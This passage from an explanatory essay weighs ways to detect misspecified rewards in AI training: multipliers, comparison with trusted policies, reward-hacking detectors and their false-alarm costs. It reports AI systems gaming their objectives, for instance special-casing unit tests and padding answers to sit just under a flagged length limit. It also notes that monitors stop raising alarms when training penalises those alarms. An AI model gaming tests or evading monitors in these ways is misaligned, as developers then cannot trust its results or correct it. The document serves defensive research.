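$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - v_i),$$

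where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the reward is below its threshold, its weight rises. If the reward overshoots, the weight falls and can become negative, so that training pushes the reward back down.

This version and a similar one, which only required the rewards to be at least as high as the thresholds, got the best separate scores. Lowering the thresholds by 10 per cent made the score level off too early, and raising them by 10 per cent pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Finding the thresholds took 10 training runs, though Moskovitz and colleagues also found a way to search for them within one longer run. Every version needs some access to the true objective, or at least to a better measure of it.

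In such a run, the rewards are supposed to end up at their thresholds, so a checker should expect this. The multipliers show how much pressure training must apply to keep the rewards there, but they can't show whether the thresholds are right, which the separate score did.

Multipliers are also hard to read from a live run. The theory behind this kind of training guarantees only that their *average* over time settles down, and it relies on assumptions that large models don't meet. A checker should therefore average over many steps. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to provide a stronger guarantee, for the final values. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that multipliers reacted too slowly with the function Moskovitz and colleagues used to keep them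 between −1 and 1, and replaced it with a cut-off at those values. The checker should also flag a multiplier that stays at its cut-off, since this may mean that no policy can satisfy the constraint.

Newer methods loosen constraints automatically. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) treats a very large multiplier as a sign that a constraint is too strict, and relaxes as few constraints as possible. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, with a setting that controls how easily constraints are loosened. Loosening a constraint makes sense if its strictness was a guess. But if the constraint protects something, a large multiplier may only mean that it is preventing what it was meant to prevent. A program can't distinguish these cases unless someone has recorded which kind each constraint is.

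### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used a different approach, which needs no limits. They built nine deliberately wrong rewards for four simulated problems: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, an Atari game and insulin doses for a diabetic patient. With five of the nine, the true reward fell as they trained larger models, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly.

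They then asked whether a program could detect the bad policies without access to the true reward. The program compared each unknown policy with one trusted policy, which people had judged acceptable. The more their actions differed in the same situations, the higher the score it gave the unknown policy. Such a detector is usually measured by its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen bad policy scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent.

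Across five tasks, the AUROC ranged from 45 to 89 per cent, and each of the three detectors fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. On the epidemic task, the worst detector did slightly worse than guessing, while another reached 88 per cent. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. But a policy can clearly differ from a trusted one without being worse, and the best way to measure the difference depended on the task.

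A boundary checker could easily have caught one of the failures. The wrong reward was the average speed of traffic where a side road joins a highway. Large models learned to stop the car they controlled on the side road so that highway traffic never had to slow down for it. This raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped car never arrived. That car's speed was at its lower limit of zero, so a program that logged each car's speed would have flagged it. The insulin problem would have been harder to catch. The larger models gave more insulin, which reduced the health risk but cost the patient more, and a dose can be too expensive without being the largest possible.

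### Detectors of reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the task as its designers intended. Detectors for it have improved a lot since 2022, but most look for suspicious behaviour instead of checking whether a solution lies at the edge of the search space.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from games and simulations. The combination caught 82 per cent of the hacked episodes, and 78 per cent of the episodes it flagged were hacked. The experts judged about 21 per cent of all episodes to be hacked, which implies that the combination wrongly flagged roughly 6 per cent of the others. Some of the detectors compare the reward with the true objective, which a designer often can't measure.

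In *RH-Detect* (2026), Quan, Opryshko and colleagues had six ordinary language models read 5,021 tasks and responses and judge whether each was a hack. The best model had an AUROC of 96 per cent. The models' false-alarm rates ranged from 2.2 to 35.3 per cent. The four strongest models were 11 to 16 points less accurate on long tasks in which an AI used tools over many turns, where a developer would most want help.

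*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports the highest detection rate. Jiang, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity as it wrote code. Combined with features of the finished files, the classifiers caught 99 per cent of shortcuts, such as special-cased tests, and falsely flagged 1 per cent of honest attempts. The researchers had prompted the model to take shortcuts. With a neutral prompt, it took them in only 0.9 per cent of attempts. In 10,000 attempts with a neutral prompt, the detector would catch about 89 of the 90 shortcuts but also flag 99 honest attempts, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Jiang and colleagues warn that accuracy has to be measured in a new environment. On a different set of coding problems, the AUROC of one version fell from 99 to 63 per cent.

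A false-alarm rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tested a monitor that reads prompts and flags those that describe a hack. The monitor wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless prompts in one setting, 5 per cent in another and 54 per cent in a third. Most of the false alarms in the third setting were prompts that told the model to cheat but that the model didn't reliably obey.

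Nobody appears to have tested whether hitting a boundary works as a general detector of wrong objectives. The closest is one of Shihab and colleagues' six detectors, which flags unusually extreme scores. 75 per cent of its flags were correct, and it caught 80 per cent of the cases in its category. But a score at a limit isn't always unusual. If a quarter of all episodes reach the maximum, a rule for outliers won't flag them.

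Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, built something closer to the checker's overall procedure. A language model writes a reward function for a simple game, such as finding a key and opening a door. A policy trains on it for 500 episodes, and a program then checks the results against rules fixed in advance. For example, if the average reward is above 0.5 but the policy succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time, the program warns that the policy may be collecting reward without finishing the task. The language model uses the warnings to rewrite the reward function.

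On one game, the success rate was 31 per cent with a single attempt at writing the reward and 87 per cent with this procedure. But much of the gain may have come from telling the language model about common mistakes. When both approaches got the same advice at the start, none of six comparisons showed a reliable difference. The success rule also gave false alarms on running tasks, which have no clear point of success. A boundary checker built on the assumption that a racing robot should use moderate power would give false alarms too.

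### What the flags would cost

Suppose a training run has 500 kinds of task and the program logs 20 quantities for each, or 10,000 quantities in all. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, each check produces about 100 false flags. If five quantities are at a limit because of a real error and the program catches four of them, a person has to review about 104 flags to find those four. At 15 minutes per flag, that takes about 26 hours, and the next check may be due the following morning.

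To cut false flags to one per check, the rate would have to be 1 in 10,000. By the calculation above, the program would need 9,999 trusted runs to set its alarm levels for that rate.

Grouping quantities that share a cause helps a little. If one bad setting pushes 200 quantities to their limits, the program can group them so that a person investigates only once. The average number of false flags stays at 100, but they come in bursts. A language model could also read the flags first and discard the obvious false ones, although the results of Quan and colleagues suggest that the choice of model would matter a lot.

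Another way to reduce false flags is to flag only the limits that the designers made a definite prediction about. That might cut the number of quantities from 10,000 to 50, with one false flag every two checks. But it would miss surprises among the other 9,950, which may be the errors the designers most need to know about.

Reruns also take compute. Google advises widening the range and searching again, but it assumes a team can run several training jobs at once. If a small sweep has 20 trials of one GPU-hour each, repeating it takes 20 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues' run with a higher length limit took about 11,300 GPU-hours to make just half of its progress. Following up 100 flags with runs that size would take over a million GPU-hours.

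A rerun would take less compute if it started from a copy of the model saved late in training. At 100 GPU-hours each, 100 of these reruns would take 10,000 GPU-hours, still almost as much as the half-run. Their results could also be misleading, because the benefit of Khatri and colleagues' higher limit took a while to appear. It seems best to estimate multipliers for all the flags and do reruns for only a handful. The check looks much more practical for small models. On the simple games with keys and doors, Wang and colleagues' test runs added at most 50 per cent to the number of training episodes.

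### Errors that raise no flag

A program can't flag a quantity that nobody logs. If the recommender's designers never thought of well-being, they wouldn't have put it on the list either. But logging a quantity is easier than putting it in an objective, because nobody has to decide how much it is worth. A designer who doesn't know how to weigh well-being against revenue can still count how many users delete their accounts. So a good list includes quantities that the reward ignores, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem suggests that those are the most likely to end up at a limit. A longer list produces more false alarms, and it still won't contain anything that nobody imagined, like the bump on Drela's wing.

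Much of what a language model learns also has no natural scale. Flattery, for example, has no maximum. A designer could have another model rate it from 0 to 10, but the limit at 10 comes from the choice of scale, and the same behaviour would reach no limit on an open-ended one. Describing the whole policy mathematically doesn't help, because the best policy is at a corner even when the reward is correct, as Karwowski and colleagues showed. The designer can instead compare the flattery with the range found in the starting model or in human writing. That may work well, but it is what Pan and colleagues' detectors did, and it has the same difficulty with harmless differences.

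The check would not distinguish code that special-cases its unit tests from an honest solution. Suppose a program has to sort lists, and the model writes code that recognises the three lists in the tests and returns the stored answers. The code isn't unusually long or slow. Only its score is at a limit, and an honest solution would also get a perfect score. Cheating doesn't always produce a perfect score, either. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of coding agents, found that some models hacked and still failed the visible tests.

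The usual way to automate the check is to use tests that the model hasn't seen. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) compares how fast the reward rises on training questions and on separate ones. If the two rise together, a training reward that reaches its ceiling is no cause for concern. If the reward on the separate questions lags far behind, the model is probably exploiting something. The comparison becomes unreliable close to the ceiling, because it divides by a rate of improvement that is almost zero there. Hidden tests are also sometimes wrong. *EvilGenie* found honest solutions that failed them and a few hacks that passed.

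*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls monitoring one symptom after another "whack-a-mole" and considers it unsustainable. The criticism also applies to a boundary checker's list. The list is worth keeping if it takes few resources and finds errors that other methods miss, but a run without flags may still be unsafe.

### Training against the flag

The checker could also stop working if developers train models to avoid its flags. Suppose it flags answers longer than 98 per cent of the length limit, and developers subtract a penalty from the reward for each flag. A model can then avoid the penalty by stopping at 97 per cent, which removes the flags but leaves its answers as padded as before.

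The survey notes that any measure used to stop or steer training is exposed to Goodhart's law. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a detector based on the text of the code stopped working once it was used as a training penalty, but the one based on internal activity kept working. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) found that monitors raised no alarms after training had directly penalised alarms. When the monitors had only shaped the reward, two of them still detected nearly all the hacks in a fixed set of examples.

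The simplest protection is to keep the flags out of the reward and show them only to people. A team that abandons every run with many flags will still be selecting for runs with few, whether the reasons for that are good or bad. But choosing among ten runs is far weaker optimisation than millions of training updates. It also helps to plot all the values instead of counting those past a threshold, because a cluster of answers at 97 per cent of the limit is easy to see on a graph.

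### An experiment that would measure its value

The direct way to test such a checker is to plant known errors in some training runs, leave others clean and compare what it flags in each group. The nine wrong rewards that Pan and colleagues built would be a good start, since their simulations are small enough to run many times. For language models, GRPO's division by answer length is an existing error with a known symptom, and Dr. GRPO, which removes that division, is the clean version.

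Some of the errors should move the optimum without pushing anything to a limit, because the checker is worse at catching these. The missing accident cost that made 100 kilometres per hour look best is an example. Some of the clean runs should have tight limits that a correct objective would reach, as the workshop's did at 4 units. Without both kinds of case, the checker would seem more accurate than it is.

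Someone who doesn't know which runs contain an error should write the list of expected limits. A third of the clean runs could be used to set the alarm levels and the rest to count false alarms. Using the same runs for both would make the false-alarm rate look too low.

The checker could be judged by whether its flags help a person find the error. Counting the runs with at least one flag wouldn't work, because with 10,000 quantities almost every run has some. For each run, one group of reviewers could get the ten flags with the largest multipliers and an hour to decide whether the reward is wrong and, if so, how. A second group would get ten quantities picked at random, because people sometimes find an error just by looking carefully. A third could get the output of a detector like Pan and colleagues'. If the reviewers with flags do no better than those with random quantities, the checker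 has no value, however many planted errors it flagged.

If reviewers with flags reported an error in 80 per cent of 50 faulty runs and 10 per cent of 50 clean ones, the margins of error would be about 11 and 8 points. Those margins are small enough to show that the flags carry information, but they leave the ratio between the two rates very uncertain. A low false-alarm rate is harder to measure. Even if reviewers raised no false alarms in 50 clean runs, the true rate could be as high as 6 per cent, and ruling out a rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 clean runs without a false alarm.

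The experiment should also record when each flag appears. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how far other detectors' estimates were from the start of the hacking in six runs where that start was known. General-purpose coding agents often noticed the hacking but dated it too early or too late. For a boundary checker, the useful number is how many steps the first relevant flag appears before true reward falls, because a later flag can't prevent the failure, although it can explain it.

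A wrong reward doesn't always do harm. Four of the nine wrong rewards that Pan and colleagues tested didn't lower the true reward, and in Karwowski and colleagues' simulations the true reward fell in less than a fifth of cases. The results should therefore separate runs where the reward was wrong from runs where the outcome was bad. A checker that flagged only the second group would miss many wrong rewards, but it might be more useful than one that flagged them all.
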